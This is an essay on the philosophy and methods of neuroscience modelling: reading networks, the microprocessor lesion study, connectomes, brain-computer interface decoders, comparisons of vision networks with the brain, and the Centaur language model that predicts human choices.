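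The same principles did not predict the network's trouble with invented words, which came largely from the triples. What the network learned about the "m" in "make" carried over to "made", which shares the triple _ma, but much less to "small". Plaut and his colleagues replaced the triples with units for single letters or letter groups and units for single sounds, arranged by whether they come before, in or after the vowel. Their networks read invented words about as well as people do. Bullinaria's networks also did without the triples. The best of them pronounced every word in the 1989 training set correctly and scored over 95% on a standard set of invented words.

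These later networks support Seidenberg's claim that a single mechanism can read without a word store. But the episode also supports McCloskey's worry. The original network's failure could have been due to its letter code, which Seidenberg and McClelland had never presented as definitive, or to its lack of rules, as defenders of the dual-route model argued. Researchers couldn't tell which by looking at the connections, so they had to build other networks to find out. The new letter code also gave the network some help by sorting letters into the kinds of groups that spelling rules use.

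Deliberately building variants is a good way to separate a theory from its incidental details. Goldsmith describes how Plaut and Tim Shallice did this for deep dyslexia, in which people with brain damage misread a word as one that looks similar or has a related meaning. An earlier network had made both kinds of error when its makers damaged it. Plaut and Shallice changed the network's layout, its training and even the definition of its task, and the errors hardly changed. All the versions settled into stable patterns of activity that corresponded to word meanings, much as a marble settles into the nearest dip.

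Goldsmith was replying to Christopher Green, who thought that networks could be serious theories only if they were literal models of the brain, made entirely from principles known to hold for neurons. Goldsmith disagreed because these theories concern what Marr called representation and algorithm, and he would have found the networks worth studying even if they had nothing to do with brains. The 1989 network, for example, was hard to interpret and also not plausible as a model of neurons, since nobody supposes that neurons have random lists of letters. Green's advice would have made it more plausible, but whether it would also have improved anyone's understanding depends on how much we can learn from complete physical details.

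### A chip that engineers already understand

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested this on the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in an Atari games console. An earlier team had dissolved the chip's casing in acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope, and worked out how its 3,510 switching transistors connect. Their simulation of the chip is accurate enough to run the original software. Jonas and Kording ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall for ten seconds each and could read the state of every transistor. Nobody played the games, because the simulation was too slow and had no working controls, so the "behaviour" they recorded was mostly a game starting up.

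Engineers explain the chip in layers. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the parts that carry it out. If the instruction is to add the numbers in two registers, small stores that each hold one number, the arithmetic unit uses a row of one-bit adders. Each adder takes a binary digit from each number, plus any carry from the column to its right, and produces a result and a new carry. An adder is made of a few logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording asked whether the usual methods of neuroscience would lead someone towards this description.

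Neuroscientists often learn what a part does by damaging it, so Jonas and Kording fixed each transistor in turn in its "on" state and checked whether each of three games still drew its first picture. The damage made no difference for 1,565 transistors, stopped all three games for 1,560, stopped two for 200, and stopped just one for 186. (These add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors studied, so one of the counts must be wrong.) No transistor on the chip is specific to a particular game, so it would be a mistake to call some of the 186 "Donkey Kong transistors".

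For example, suppose the damage fixes the carry from the fourth column of the adder at 0. The chip will still get 7 + 1 right, because 0111 + 0001 = 1000 produces no carry from the fourth column. But it will calculate 8 + 8 as 0 instead of 16. If Donkey Kong is the only game that adds 8 and 8 before its first picture, only Donkey Kong will fail.

Recordings of single transistors were just as misleading. In neuroscience, a tuning curve plots a neuron's firing rate against some feature of the world. Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a "spike" and plotted the rate against the brightness of the last pixel drawn. A few transistors had strong, tidy tuning curves, yet none of the five they present is directly involved in setting brightness. Their activity probably varied with brightness because both change as the game moves from one stage to the next.

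They also averaged activity over regions of the chip, as brain scanners and some electrodes do for brain tissue. The averages looked a lot like brain signals, with rhythms that differed between regions. Some researchers treat such rhythms in brains as clues to how regions compute or communicate. On the chip, the rhythms were by-products of the computation and were little help in tracing where information went.

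In another analysis, pairs of transistors were almost uncorrelated, which suggests that they act independently, but assuming independence gave a very poor description of 64 transistors together. The same thing can happen with three switches. Let A and B each be on or off at random, and let C be on when exactly one of them is on. Any two switches are independent. If all three were independent, they would all be on an eighth of the time, but they never are. Neuroscientists also find weak correlations between pairs of neurons and strong overall coordination in brains, so this pattern doesn't distinguish a brain from a chip.

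Some methods did find real structure. One program took the part of the chip that contains three of the registers and grouped its transistors by their connections. It separated the transistors that store a digital state from those that mostly invert signals, and found a group that controls how the registers exchange data with the rest of the chip. Jonas and Kording call this superficially impressive, pointing out that the chip has only one physical type of transistor. That seems a little harsh, since the groups reflect real differences in what the transistors do. But we can't learn from the groups that the registers hold numbers or what the chip does with them.

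Granger causality is a method for working out which regions influence which. It tests whether the past activity of region X improves a prediction of region Y that already uses Y's past. On the chip, it correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, a register that holds the results of arithmetic. But it missed the influence in the other direction during Pitfall, and during Donkey Kong it reported communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently.

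Finally, Jonas and Kording compressed the activity of all the transistors into six underlying signals, a number they picked by hand because it gave the most interpretable results. They compared these with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Some matched the chip's clock, and one matched the signal for switching between reading and writing memory. Similar matches in brain recordings often lead researchers to conclude that the brain "cares about" a variable. The matches in the chip were genuine, but they revealed almost nothing about how it processes information.

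The methods did find some true things, but the true findings looked just like the false ones. Jonas and Kording could tell which of the Granger results to believe only because they already knew how the chip works, and neuroscientists don't have that knowledge of a brain. Even a list of all the true findings wouldn't include an adder or a cycle of fetching and decoding instructions.

### Is the comparison fair?

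A chip is an odd substitute for a brain because it handles instructions one after another, while neurons work in parallel, and a typical neuron has thousands of times as many inputs as a transistor. A few people also designed the chip over a few years, whereas brains evolved. Jonas and Kording acknowledge these differences and advise caution about generalising. A brain can also compensate for the loss of single cells, while one faulty transistor often stops the chip, so damage to small parts needn't mean the same thing in both.

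They reply that many of the differences should make the chip easier to understand. It has one type of transistor, while the human brain has hundreds of types of neuron, and it does exactly the same thing every time. An experimenter can record and alter all of it. If a method can't find the organisation of a system like that, they see little reason to trust it on a brain. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* adds a further difficulty for neuroscientists: we know that the chip breaks down neatly into modules, but we don't know whether the brain does. The chip's designers needed parts they could understand, but Thompson's evolved circuit shows that a system can work without them.

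The reply is convincing about methods that search through recordings without a hypothesis, but less so about neuroscience as a whole. Carr and Konishi found the owl's delay lines because they knew from Jeffress's theory what to look for, and researchers identified the fly's compass with interventions designed to test a specific theory. Jonas and Kording grant that they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip contained some, and that damage would have been more informative if they had controlled which instructions the chip was executing. They chose not to write their own code for the chip because biologists can't do that with an animal. But biologists do choose their tasks carefully, and a monkey judging moving dots is doing something much narrower than a chip starting up Donkey Kong.

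### The wiring of a worm and a fly

Biologists have long hoped that a full wiring diagram, or connectome, would help them understand the brain. Jonas and Kording couldn't have simulated the chip without its wiring diagram, but the wiring was enough only because engineers know exactly how a transistor responds to its inputs. To simulate neurons, we would also need to know which chemical signals each cell uses and how strongly and quickly it reacts, and a connectome contains little of this.

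The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and John White and colleagues published their wiring in 1986. The wiring diagram has been very useful when combined with interventions. For example, Martin Chalfie and colleagues killed chosen cells with a laser and used the diagram to explain how the worm backs away from a touch on the head. But the wiring isn't a reliable guide to how signals spread. In 2023, Francesco Randi and colleagues activated the worm's neurons one at a time while recording from the others, and the signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring. This is partly because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they aren't directly connected to, and these routes don't appear in a wiring diagram.

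In 2024, a large consortium published the first wiring diagram of an adult fly's whole brain, which covers about 139,000 neurons. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned it into a simulation with very simple neurons that all had the same basic properties. When they activated the simulated cells that taste sugar, the simulation correctly identified other cells that respond to taste and that the fly needs to start feeding. For a short path from a sense organ to a movement, the wiring and a guess about each cell's main chemical signal can therefore predict a lot about which cells are involved.

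Knowing a circuit's wiring helps less when its behaviour depends on activity that circulates and sustains itself. In 2025, Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar studied this with pairs of simulated networks. The two networks in a pair had the same connections, with the same strengths, but one had to learn the properties of its individual cells by training on the other's task. After training, it could often do the task even though its cells' activity was quite different, so networks with identical wiring can be equivalent only in behaviour. Recordings from a small share of the other network's cells were often enough to make the rest of the activity match too.

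The fly's compass also depends on properties of its cells that the wiring doesn't reveal. But researchers understand it better than most of the fly's brain, largely because theorists had described a ring of cells long before anyone traced the wiring, so the anatomists knew what pattern to look for.

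## Predicting neurons: simple equations against deep networks

Researchers have no agreed theory like the ring attractor for the motor cortex, a part of the brain that helps control voluntary movement. Engineers still use recordings from electrodes implanted there in people with paralysis. They pass the recordings to a decoder, a program that estimates the person's intended movement and moves a cursor or robotic arm accordingly.

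Many decoders rely on an encoding model, which uses the movement a person intends to predict how fast a neuron will fire. The decoder then works backwards from the firing to the movement. In *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience*, the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta (2020) traces three generations of decoders and argues that they became harder to understand as they became more accurate.

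### Four neurons and an arrow

Many neurons in a monkey's motor cortex fire fastest when the animal reaches in one particular direction, and more slowly the further the reach is from that direction. The usual equation, as *Uniform and Non-uniform Perturbations* and other papers on decoders give it, is a cosine:

f = b + m cos θ

Here f is the neuron's firing rate, b is its background rate, m is how strongly direction affects firing, and θ is the angle between the neuron's preferred direction and the intended movement. The neuron fires at b + m for movements in its preferred direction, at b for movements at right angles to it, and at b − m for movements in the opposite direction.

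One neuron can't identify a direction, because it fires equally fast for a movement 37 degrees to either side of its favourite. Georgopoulos, Schwartz and Kettner (1986), in *Neuronal Population Coding of Movement Direction*, combined many neurons instead. Their method, the population vector, gives each neuron an arrow of length 1 in its preferred direction. As *Decoding arm speed during reaching* sets it out, we first rescale each firing rate:

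r = (f − b) / m

We then multiply each neuron's arrow by its r and add up the results. A negative r reverses the arrow.

Suppose we record from four neurons, each with a background rate of 20 spikes per second and an m of 10. The person intends to move to the right and upwards, at 37 degrees above the horizontal. The cosine of 37 degrees is about 0.8 and the sine about 0.6, so the equation gives these rates:

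| Preferred direction | Firing rate | r | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 28 | 0.8 | 0.8 to the right |
| Up | 26 | 0.6 | 0.6 upwards |
| Left | 12 | −0.8 | 0.8 to the right |
| Down | 14 | −0.6 | 0.6 upwards |

The total is 1.6 to the right and 1.2 upwards, an arrow at 37 degrees. Georgopoulos, Kettner and Schwartz described the same kind of code for three-dimensional reaches, using 475 neurons, in *Primate motor cortex and free arm movements to visual targets in three-dimensional space* (1988).

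The method assumes that a typical neuron's response follows a cosine and that the neurons' preferred directions are evenly spread. According to Chirimuuta, both assumptions are false, yet researchers used the method for nearly three decades.

### Why a biased decoder still worked

An uneven spread of preferred directions can shift the arrow. Suppose our four neurons include a second one that prefers up instead of the one that prefers left. For the same intended movement, their contributions now add up to 0.8 to the right and 1.8 upwards, so the arrow points at 66 degrees instead of 37.

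Someone using this decoder would see the cursor climb too steeply and would learn to aim lower. To move the cursor at 37 degrees, they would aim at 14 degrees, and the neurons would contribute 0.97 to the right and 0.73 upwards. Aiming lower cancels the decoder's error, but the decoder is still as wrong as before.

Koyama, Chase and colleagues (2010) compared nine decoders in *Comparison of brain-computer interface decoding algorithms in open-loop and closed-loop control*. When the decoders reconstructed movements from stored recordings, so that subjects could not correct errors, accuracy depended most on whether the decoder assumed that the neurons' preferred directions were evenly spread and on how it smoothed the cursor's path. In live control, the subjects compensated for the directional bias, and smoothing became the most important difference between the algorithms.

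The shape of the tuning curve mattered relatively little even on stored recordings. One reason is that sideways pulls on the arrow can cancel. If many neurons have evenly spread preferred directions and symmetrical tuning curves, those that prefer directions to the left of the movement pull the arrow sideways as much as those that prefer directions to the right. The arrow then points the right way whether or not the curve is a cosine, as long as neurons fire faster for directions near their preferred one.

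The population vector can do badly when there is no user to correct it. *Population coding in mouse visual cortex* compared several ways of reading the direction of a moving pattern from mouse neurons, and the population vector performed worst. The neurons' preferred directions were unevenly distributed, and most neurons responded to movement both ways along a line, such as up and down, so an arrow pointing only one way misdescribed them.

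So in live use, part of a decoder's performance comes from the animal, and good control of a cursor is weak evidence that the decoder contains a correct theory of motor cortex. In a more extreme demonstration in 2009, Karunesh Ganguly and Jose Carmena shuffled a decoder's weights, and monkeys still learned to use it over several days.

The population vector's readability still had a practical use. *Uniform and Non-uniform Perturbations in Brain-Machine Interface Task Elicit Similar Neural Strategies* used the population vector to study how neurons adapt when experimenters interfere with a decoder. The researchers acknowledged that other decoders gave smoother and better control, but chose this one largely because it made changes in each neuron's tuning easier to measure.

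### What better decoders gained

The Kalman filter, which Wu and colleagues brought into this field in 2006, improves on the population vector by expecting movements to be smooth. At each moment it predicts the next velocity from its previous estimate, then uses the neurons' latest activity to correct the prediction:

new estimate = prediction + K × (reading − prediction)

K depends on how reliable the prediction and the neural reading are. If the prediction error has a variance of 1 and the reading error has a variance of 3, K is 1/(1 + 3), or 0.25. A prediction of 10 centimetres per second and a reading of 18 then give an estimate of 12. Random jitter in the neurons therefore moves the cursor only a quarter as far as it would if the filter used the reading alone.

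The filter is more complicated than adding arrows, but we can still predict its behavior. Noisier electrodes should lower K and make the cursor steadier but slower to change course. The filter also keeps the relationship between firing and movement linear. Much of its advantage comes from its assumptions about movement, so we learn little about neurons from its success.

Some versions allow a curved relationship. *An Improved Unscented Kalman Filter Based Decoder for Cortical Brain-Machine Interfaces* compared one such version with a strong linear filter, using a score in bits per second that combines speed and accuracy. The linear filter scored 0.67 in both monkeys, while the curved version scored 0.98 in one but only 0.68 in the other. Another nonlinear filter did worse than the linear one in both monkeys, so a more flexible equation doesn't guarantee better control.

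The third generation of decoders uses trained networks. In 2012 and 2016, David Sussillo and colleagues in Krishna Shenoy's group trained recurrent networks, which have feedback loops, to turn neural activity into movement. Their decoders outperformed Kalman filters in speed and accuracy and were less affected by day-to-day changes in the recordings.

Linear decoders struggle with such changes because they give each recording channel a single weight. Suppose a channel is active for movements to the right on Monday, but the electrode shifts overnight and on Tuesday the channel is active for movements to the left. The best single weight for both days is about zero, so the decoder mostly ignores the channel. A network can use the pattern on other channels to detect the shift and reverse how it interprets this one. It can therefore learn from months of recordings that a linear decoder could not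 fit well.

In 2020, Chirimuuta noted that human trials had not yet shown such networks to work well in everyday tasks, partly because the networks need a lot of computing power. Human tests have advanced since then. *A high-performance brain–computer interface for finger decoding and quadcopter game control* (2025) describes a man with paralysis who used a network without feedback loops to control virtual fingers in real time. His decoded finger movements could also steer a quadcopter in a game.

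The drawback is that nobody writes down how firing relates to movement. Training stores that relationship in the connection strengths, and the engineers can read every number and still be unable to describe the relationship.

### Foreseeing what a model will do

The philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks think we would not count an oracle as a scientific theory if it always predicted correctly but gave no clue to how. Drawing on remarks by the physicists Werner Heisenberg and Richard Feynman, de Regt proposes that a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences in outline without doing exact calculations. Their ability to do this depends on their training as well as on the theory.

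We can tell without doing any arithmetic that the population vector will turn upwards if the neuron that prefers up fires faster. With the recurrent network, we generally have to run it to find out what such a change would do.

Chirimuuta traces this difference to four properties that the older models have and the networks lack. We can draw a picture of how the older models work, they rest on explicit assumptions about what neurons do, their outputs are roughly proportional to their inputs, and we know the function they compute. She finds the same pattern in vision, where networks predict responses to films and photographs much better than hand-written equations do.

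She attributes this to the complicated, nonlinear way real neurons respond. A simple equation can approximate their responses only under restricted conditions, such as stereotyped reaches in a laboratory. An accurate model needs many more terms, which make it hard to read. She therefore expects the trade-off to last even if someone recovers the network's full equation, because that equation would be too long for anyone to foresee its consequences. She expects the same trade-off wherever simple functions fit a system badly and scientists need predictions outside the laboratory, but not in every science.

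The argument is convincing about whole equations, but we can also study a network piece by piece. In 2019, Hidenori Tanaka and colleagues took a network trained to predict how retinal cells respond to films and looked for the parts that produced particular responses, such as a burst of activity when a regular series of flashes stops. They reduced the network to small circuits that explained several such effects. The circuits are readable, but no single model is both readable and as accurate as the whole network. Chirimuuta's comparison with older models also sets a high standard, since a network could be harder to read than the population vector and still be readable enough to answer many questions.

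More surprisingly, she concludes that understanding does not require literal truth. The readable models are false, so if they give us understanding, it can't consist of true beliefs about the brain. She and de Regt regard simplification and even distortion as necessary for understanding, since a completely faithful copy would be as hard to understand as the original (Bonini's paradox).

Someone who thinks understanding requires truth can reply that we learn from the population vector only what it gets right. It may be true that neurons preferring up tend to be more active during upward movements, even if their tuning curves aren't cosines and their preferred directions aren't evenly spread. On this view, the false assumptions only make the sum easy to calculate.

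This reply is harder to apply if the model is wrong about what the neurons do. *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System* concludes that a dynamical system explains the neurons' activity better than tuning to movement does. In a dynamical system, the neurons' current activity helps determine what they do next, as a pendulum's position and speed determine its next swing. A neuron in such a system can have a preferred direction even if its job isn't to signal direction, much as transistors in the microprocessor had tuning curves for a pixel's brightness. The population vector would still help us understand the decoder and some correlations in the brain, but it would mislead us about the purpose of the activity.

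Chirimuuta has since developed a broader account of simplification in neuroscience. BJPS Review of Books' *Mazviita Chirimuuta, The Brain Abstracted* says her later view, "haptic realism", compares neuroscience to exploring an object by touch. On this view, scientists work with real systems but partly construct what they study by removing brains from their normal surroundings and manipulating them. The stereotyped reaches in decoder experiments fit this description well.

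### When a model's parts have to match

In 2011, the philosophers David Kaplan and Carl Craver proposed a stricter requirement, called model-to-mechanism mapping. Under this requirement, a model explains how the brain does something only if its variables correspond to parts, activities or properties of the mechanism, and the relationships between the variables correspond to causes and effects among them. The model can omit most of the brain, but whatever it uses to explain must have a counterpart there, so the requirement demands some implementational plausibility.

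The population vector is readable but has trouble meeting this requirement. Its firing rates belong to real neurons, but a scientist's program draws the arrows and adds them up. The recurrent decoders also fail, since their builders never meant the units to represent neurons. Chirimuuta accepts this because she is interested in models of what neurons compute and does not think those models have to describe how they compute it.

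Other networks are more serious candidates. Engineers can train a multilayer network to recognise objects in photographs, then compare its layers with the monkey's ventral visual stream, a series of brain areas that runs from V1 (the primary visual cortex) through V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). The network trains only on labelled photographs, and researchers use the monkey's neural data afterwards to test it.

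In the paired papers *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, Cao and Yamins (2021) argue that such a network can meet Kaplan and Craver's requirement at a suitable level of abstraction, even if its individual units don't correspond to individual neurons. Their version of the requirement, 3M++, requires a description that is abstract but detailed enough to run, and then a match between the model and a brain by the same rules we would use to match one animal's brain to another's.

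The second step addresses a real difficulty, which is that a neuron in one monkey has no exact counterpart in another. Instead of matching single neurons, we might compare whole areas by testing whether a weighted sum of neurons in the first monkey predicts each neuron in the second. If a weighted sum is good enough for comparing two monkeys, it seems unfair to demand a one-to-one match between a monkey and a network.

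It does make the requirement easier to meet, because the procedure that finds the weights can combine units in ways the network never does. As with the battery probe, a good match therefore doesn't show that the network uses the information the way the brain does.

### Measuring a network against another brain

Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, use the comparison between animals as the pass mark for models. Alan Turing's test compared a machine's behaviour with a person's. Their version also compares internal activity, so matching behaviour isn't enough to pass.

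The researcher picks a measure of similarity and applies it to every pair of animals, then to the model and each animal. A model passes if it differs from the animals no more than they differ from one another. The proposal doesn't specify a measure, since different scientific questions require different ones.

Suppose three monkeys' responses to a set of pictures have similarities of 0.60, 0.62 and 0.64 for the three possible pairs, and a network scores 0.57, 0.58 and 0.59 against the same monkeys. The network's average score is about 94% of the average between monkeys. Researchers often compare a model instead with the best score that the noise in the recordings would allow. If that is 0.80, the network reaches only about 73% of it and seems to need a lot of work, but another monkey would reach only about 78%.

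The example also shows a weakness in the proposed statistics. The definition requires, in part, that a test such as a comparison of ranks fail to find a difference between the two sets of scores. The network is worse than every pair of monkeys here, but there are only 20 ways to divide six scores into two groups of three. Even the most lopsided division has a two-sided probability of 1 in 10, so with this few animals the test can't reach the usual 5% threshold, and any model would pass it. The definition also requires that the model's differences not be systematically larger, and in such small studies only that condition can rule a model out.

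By this standard, some models are already close. Feather and colleagues report that networks reach about 90% of the consistency between animals on common tests of monkey IT and mouse visual cortex, and come close to it in a region that rats and mice use to navigate. The best models fall far short in monkeys' dorsomedial frontal cortex, and models of human hearing also show a clear gap. Feather and colleagues warn that a model may pass because the test is too easy. A richer set of pictures could reveal differences between a network and a brain that it currently matches.

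### Do hard tasks leave few solutions?

Cao and Yamins explain the surprising resemblance between networks trained on photographs and monkeys' neurons with the contravariance principle: the harder a task is, the fewer mechanisms can do it. So if a network and a brain both solve a hard enough problem, they have probably arrived at similar solutions. This claim is more ambitious than 3M++, which concerns only how we should compare networks and brains.

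A simple count shows why the idea is attractive. A device with three on-off inputs and one on-off output can receive eight different patterns, and there are 256 possible rules for responding to them. If we require the right answer to one pattern, 128 rules remain. Each further requirement halves the number, so only one rule remains after all eight.

But one rule can have many mechanisms. Suppose a device with three inputs has to switch on when an odd number of them are on. It could look up the answer in a table of eight entries, or compare the first two inputs and then compare the result with the third. With 30 inputs, the table becomes impractical because it would need more than a billion entries, while 29 comparisons would be enough. Yet the device could make those comparisons one after another or in pairs, like a knockout tournament. So a hard task narrows the choice of mechanism only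 when resources are limited, and even then it may leave several options.

Cao and Yamins recognise that the available designs matter. In the second of their papers, they imagine all the possible settings of a given type of network as a landscape, where height is performance. If the landscape has one peak, anything that does the task well must end up near it, but if it has many distant peaks, the solution we observe is largely an accident of history. We need experiments to find out which kind of landscape we have.

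Their main evidence is that networks trained to recognise objects predicted neurons in V1, V4 and IT as well as, or better than, models fitted directly to neural data. The training task very likely contributed to this result. Feather and colleagues add that the biggest improvements in predicting these neurons came from advances in artificial intelligence, such as deeper networks and better training objectives. They also point to signs that successful networks develop representations similar to one another's. We would expect all of this if better solutions were more alike.

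The same paper reports that scores for matching brains have since levelled off or even fallen, contrary to what the principle would suggest. It also reports that training on more pictures makes networks behave more like people but does not seem to be enough to make them match neurons better. Drew Linsley and colleagues reported in 2023 that networks had become worse models of IT as they became more accurate at recognising objects.

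Some evidence also suggests that networks and brains differ in their order of processing. In *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues discuss a 2022 experiment in which Sexton and Love replaced the activity of a network's layers with brain activity to see whether the network could still categorise pictures. If successive layers corresponded to successive brain areas, activity from early areas should have worked best in early layers, but it worked only in a late one. The experiment is more informative than a similarity score because it tests whether the rest of the network can use the brain activity.

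A defender of the principle can say that networks and brains don't perform the same task. The standard collection of training photographs includes over a hundred breeds of dog, which monkeys don't need to tell apart, and monkeys use their eyes for much more than classifying objects. Cao and Yamins do specify that the task should matter in the animal's life. But if we can blame every mismatch on the choice of task, the principle predicts very little. It becomes testable when researchers name the task in advance, train networks on harder versions of it, and check whether the networks become more similar to the brain.

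The evidence so far suggests that a network and a brain that perform the same demanding task and have roughly similar layouts are likely to share some similarities, especially in the broad kinds of features that each stage responds to. But we can't assume that the best-performing network is the most brain-like, or that a particular circuit in the network exists in the brain.

Even the modest version gives an answer to Chirimuuta's complaint that networks predict how neurons will respond but don't explain why they respond that way rather than another. Cao and Yamins say that V1 responds as it does because it is the first stage of a system that has to recognise objects. We can investigate this without reading all the connections, by changing the network's task or layout and seeing which of its features change. This answer isn't available for the motor decoders, because they are trained to translate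 recorded activity into movement, which is a problem for engineers rather than one the motor cortex has to solve.

### Prediction first, or understanding first?

Researchers still disagree about what to do with models that predict well. Feather and colleagues think it makes sense to find accurate models first and explain them afterwards, as engineers built steam engines before physicists developed thermodynamics. They regard interpretability as largely subjective, and point out that hand-built, readable models have repeatedly failed to predict large populations of neurons. They also value the complete access that a network allows, although researchers will still need good hypotheses to test, as with the microprocessor.

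Colaço and colleagues, including Craver, think the question "do deep networks explain vision?" is badly posed. A network might explain why V1 responds to edges without explaining colour vision. Its layered structure might be part of an explanation even if its learning rule is not. They also separate two complaints about intelligibility. We may not understand the network itself, or we may not understand why a weighted sum of its units should correspond to a neuron. Progress in interpreting networks would help with the first problem but might not help with the second.

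Others worry that prediction will replace understanding. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* compares this prospect to astronomy before Kepler, when astronomers used circles upon circles to predict the planets' positions for a thousand years. It describes a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, that learned to predict simulated orbits without discovering the laws that produce them. Apparently, there are many ways to predict a planet's next position that don't involve gravity. *Trading places*, another essay in the same magazine, argues that neuroscience would lose important insights if prediction completely replaced explanation.

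Park, de Polavieja and colleagues (2026), in *Integrative neurocybernetic modeling in the era of large-scale neuroscience*, want large networks to help build readable models, not replace them. One technique is distillation, in which a smaller or more structured model learns from a network already trained on the data. They give a decision circuit much like Wang's as an example of a useful model. A black box might predict the same choices more accurately, but the circuit lets us predict the effect of weaker inhibition and learn something when the prediction is wrong.

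They also report that transformers trained on neural recordings tend to stop improving as they get bigger, but keep improving with more data, which is scarce. Models with suitable assumptions built into their structure are less affected by the shortage. If those assumptions reflect how brains are organised, they could make a model both more accurate and easier to understand, at least until there are enough recordings for a network to learn the same structure from them.

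## Predicting people's choices: a large language model, tiny networks and short programs

Psychologists who study decisions usually work with simpler data than recordings of thousands of neurons. For each participant, they have a list of what the person saw, which button they pressed and what they won. Researchers now use three very different kinds of model to predict the person's next choice: a language model with 70 billion adjustable numbers, networks with as few as one unit, and short programs that a language model writes.

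### A language model trained on ten million choices

Classical models treat gambling and memory separately. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) wanted a single model to cover both, and much else. They rewrote 160 experiments as plain text. Each transcript gives the instructions, then everything one participant saw and did, with the participant's choices in double angle brackets. The collection, Psych-101, contains about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people.

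They then trained Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, to predict the text inside the brackets. Llama's own connection strengths stayed fixed. Beside each large table of strengths, W, they added two thin tables, L₁ and L₂, so that an input X now produces

Y = XW + αXL₁L₂

where α sets how much the addition counts. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it holds a million numbers, but L₁ (1,000 by 8) and L₂ (8 by 1,000) hold only 16,000 between them. The additions came to 0.15% of Llama's size, and training them took about five days on one graphics processor. Binz and colleagues named the result Centaur.

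A model's score is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to each button a person pressed. Lower scores are better. A model that gave probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5 to the buttons pressed in two choices would score (0.22 + 0.69)/2, or about 0.46, and guessing between two buttons scores 0.69.

On people whose data it had not trained on, Centaur averaged 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama and 0.56 for 14 classical models that cover most of the experiments. In other words, Centaur typically gave the button the person pressed a probability of about 64%, and the classical models about 57%. Centaur beat the classical models in all but one of the experiments where the researchers compared them.

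Centaur also did well on some experiments outside its training data. Psych-101 includes a planning task about spaceships that visit planets in search of treasure. On another team's version, which replaced the spaceships with magic carpets, Centaur scored 0.51 and the classical model 0.61. On a task with three options, Centaur scored 0.42 and the classical model 0.98. Psych-101 had similar tasks, but only with two options or with more than three. Guessing among three options scores 1.10, so the classical model had learned almost nothing that carried over to this task.

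The main comparison favours Centaur because each classical model used the same parameter values for everybody, although psychologists often fit such models to each person separately. Centaur receives a participant's earlier choices before it predicts the next one, so it can adjust to a cautious or impulsive person. Some of its margin may therefore come from adapting to individuals rather than from a better account of how people choose.

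### Long lists of digits and an order to press J

The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues tested Centaur on tasks where human limits are well known. Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, a repost of a 2025 news article from Science, reports that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people usually recall about seven. With a suitable prompt, it also "responded" in 1 millisecond.

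The objection about response times is the weaker of the two, because a prompt about milliseconds doesn't test what Binz and colleagues measured. They estimated response times from how evenly Centaur spread its probabilities over the options, since people take longer when they are less certain. These estimates matched people's times better than estimates from the classical models did. The objection about digits is harder to dismiss, because Psych-101 includes memory experiments and Centaur still has no human limit on its memory. It can use the whole transcript at every step, and nothing in its design makes it forget.

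In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues add that nobody had severely tested the model on the effects that matter most for theories. They also argue that we would not learn much about the mind even if it passed, because a successful prediction isn't an explanation.

At Zhejiang University, Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur needs its instructions. They took the four tasks on which it predicted people best. In one of these, participants learn which trees grow well in which of two gardens, and press one key to plant a tree and another to reject it. Liu and Ding altered the transcripts in three ways:

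- They deleted the instructions but kept the record of what each person saw and did.
- They replaced the instructions with an order to output the letter J after every opening double bracket.
- They deleted everything except the choices themselves.

Centaur did worse on all the altered transcripts than on the originals, so it does use the missing text. But without instructions, or with an instruction to output J, it still beat the classical models on all four tasks. Given only the choices, it beat them on two. In an earlier preprint, *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu found that Centaur stayed well ahead after they removed crucial information from the instructions.

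Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical patterns. Centaur's failure to follow the order to output J is weak evidence for this. Its training rewarded it for predicting which key the participant pressed, and the transcript shows a participant who often pressed other keys, so a person betting on the next key would ignore the order too.

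The result with only the choices is stronger evidence. A list of keys contains no trees, gardens or points, so a model can only use habits such as repeating or alternating. If someone repeats their last choice 80% of the time, a model that uses only this fact scores 0.50 (lower is better), compared with the classical models' average of 0.56 across all the experiments. Repetition is a real habit, so it is fair that a classical model that leaves it out scores worse. But a margin that comes from repetition isn't evidence of how people learn about trees.

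In *Toward an automated science of the mind*, Jagadish, Rmus and colleagues (2026), who include Binz and Eric Schulz from the Centaur project, concede much of this. They accept that such models may use shortcuts, drift towards an average participant and fail on really new experiments, although they think the evidence shows some ability to generalise. They recommend using the models to generate hypotheses, not as a substitute for the truth about people, and testing them on tasks designed to expose shortcuts.

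### How Centaur improved a readable model

Binz and colleagues had already used Centaur in this way, on an experiment in which people choose between two products. Four experts rate each product as good (1) or not (0), and some experts are more reliable than others. The original study considered three strategies, each of which gives the experts weights and adds up the weights of those who like the product:

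| Strategy | Weights, from the most to the least reliable expert |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 |
| Count the good ratings | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Trust the best expert who disagrees | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 |

The researchers showed people's choices to DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons in text, and asked it to explain them. One of its explanations was that people count the good ratings and follow the most reliable expert only to break a tie. Written as an equation, this explanation predicted choices better than any of the three original strategies but worse than Centaur (181.7 versus 72.5, where lower is better).

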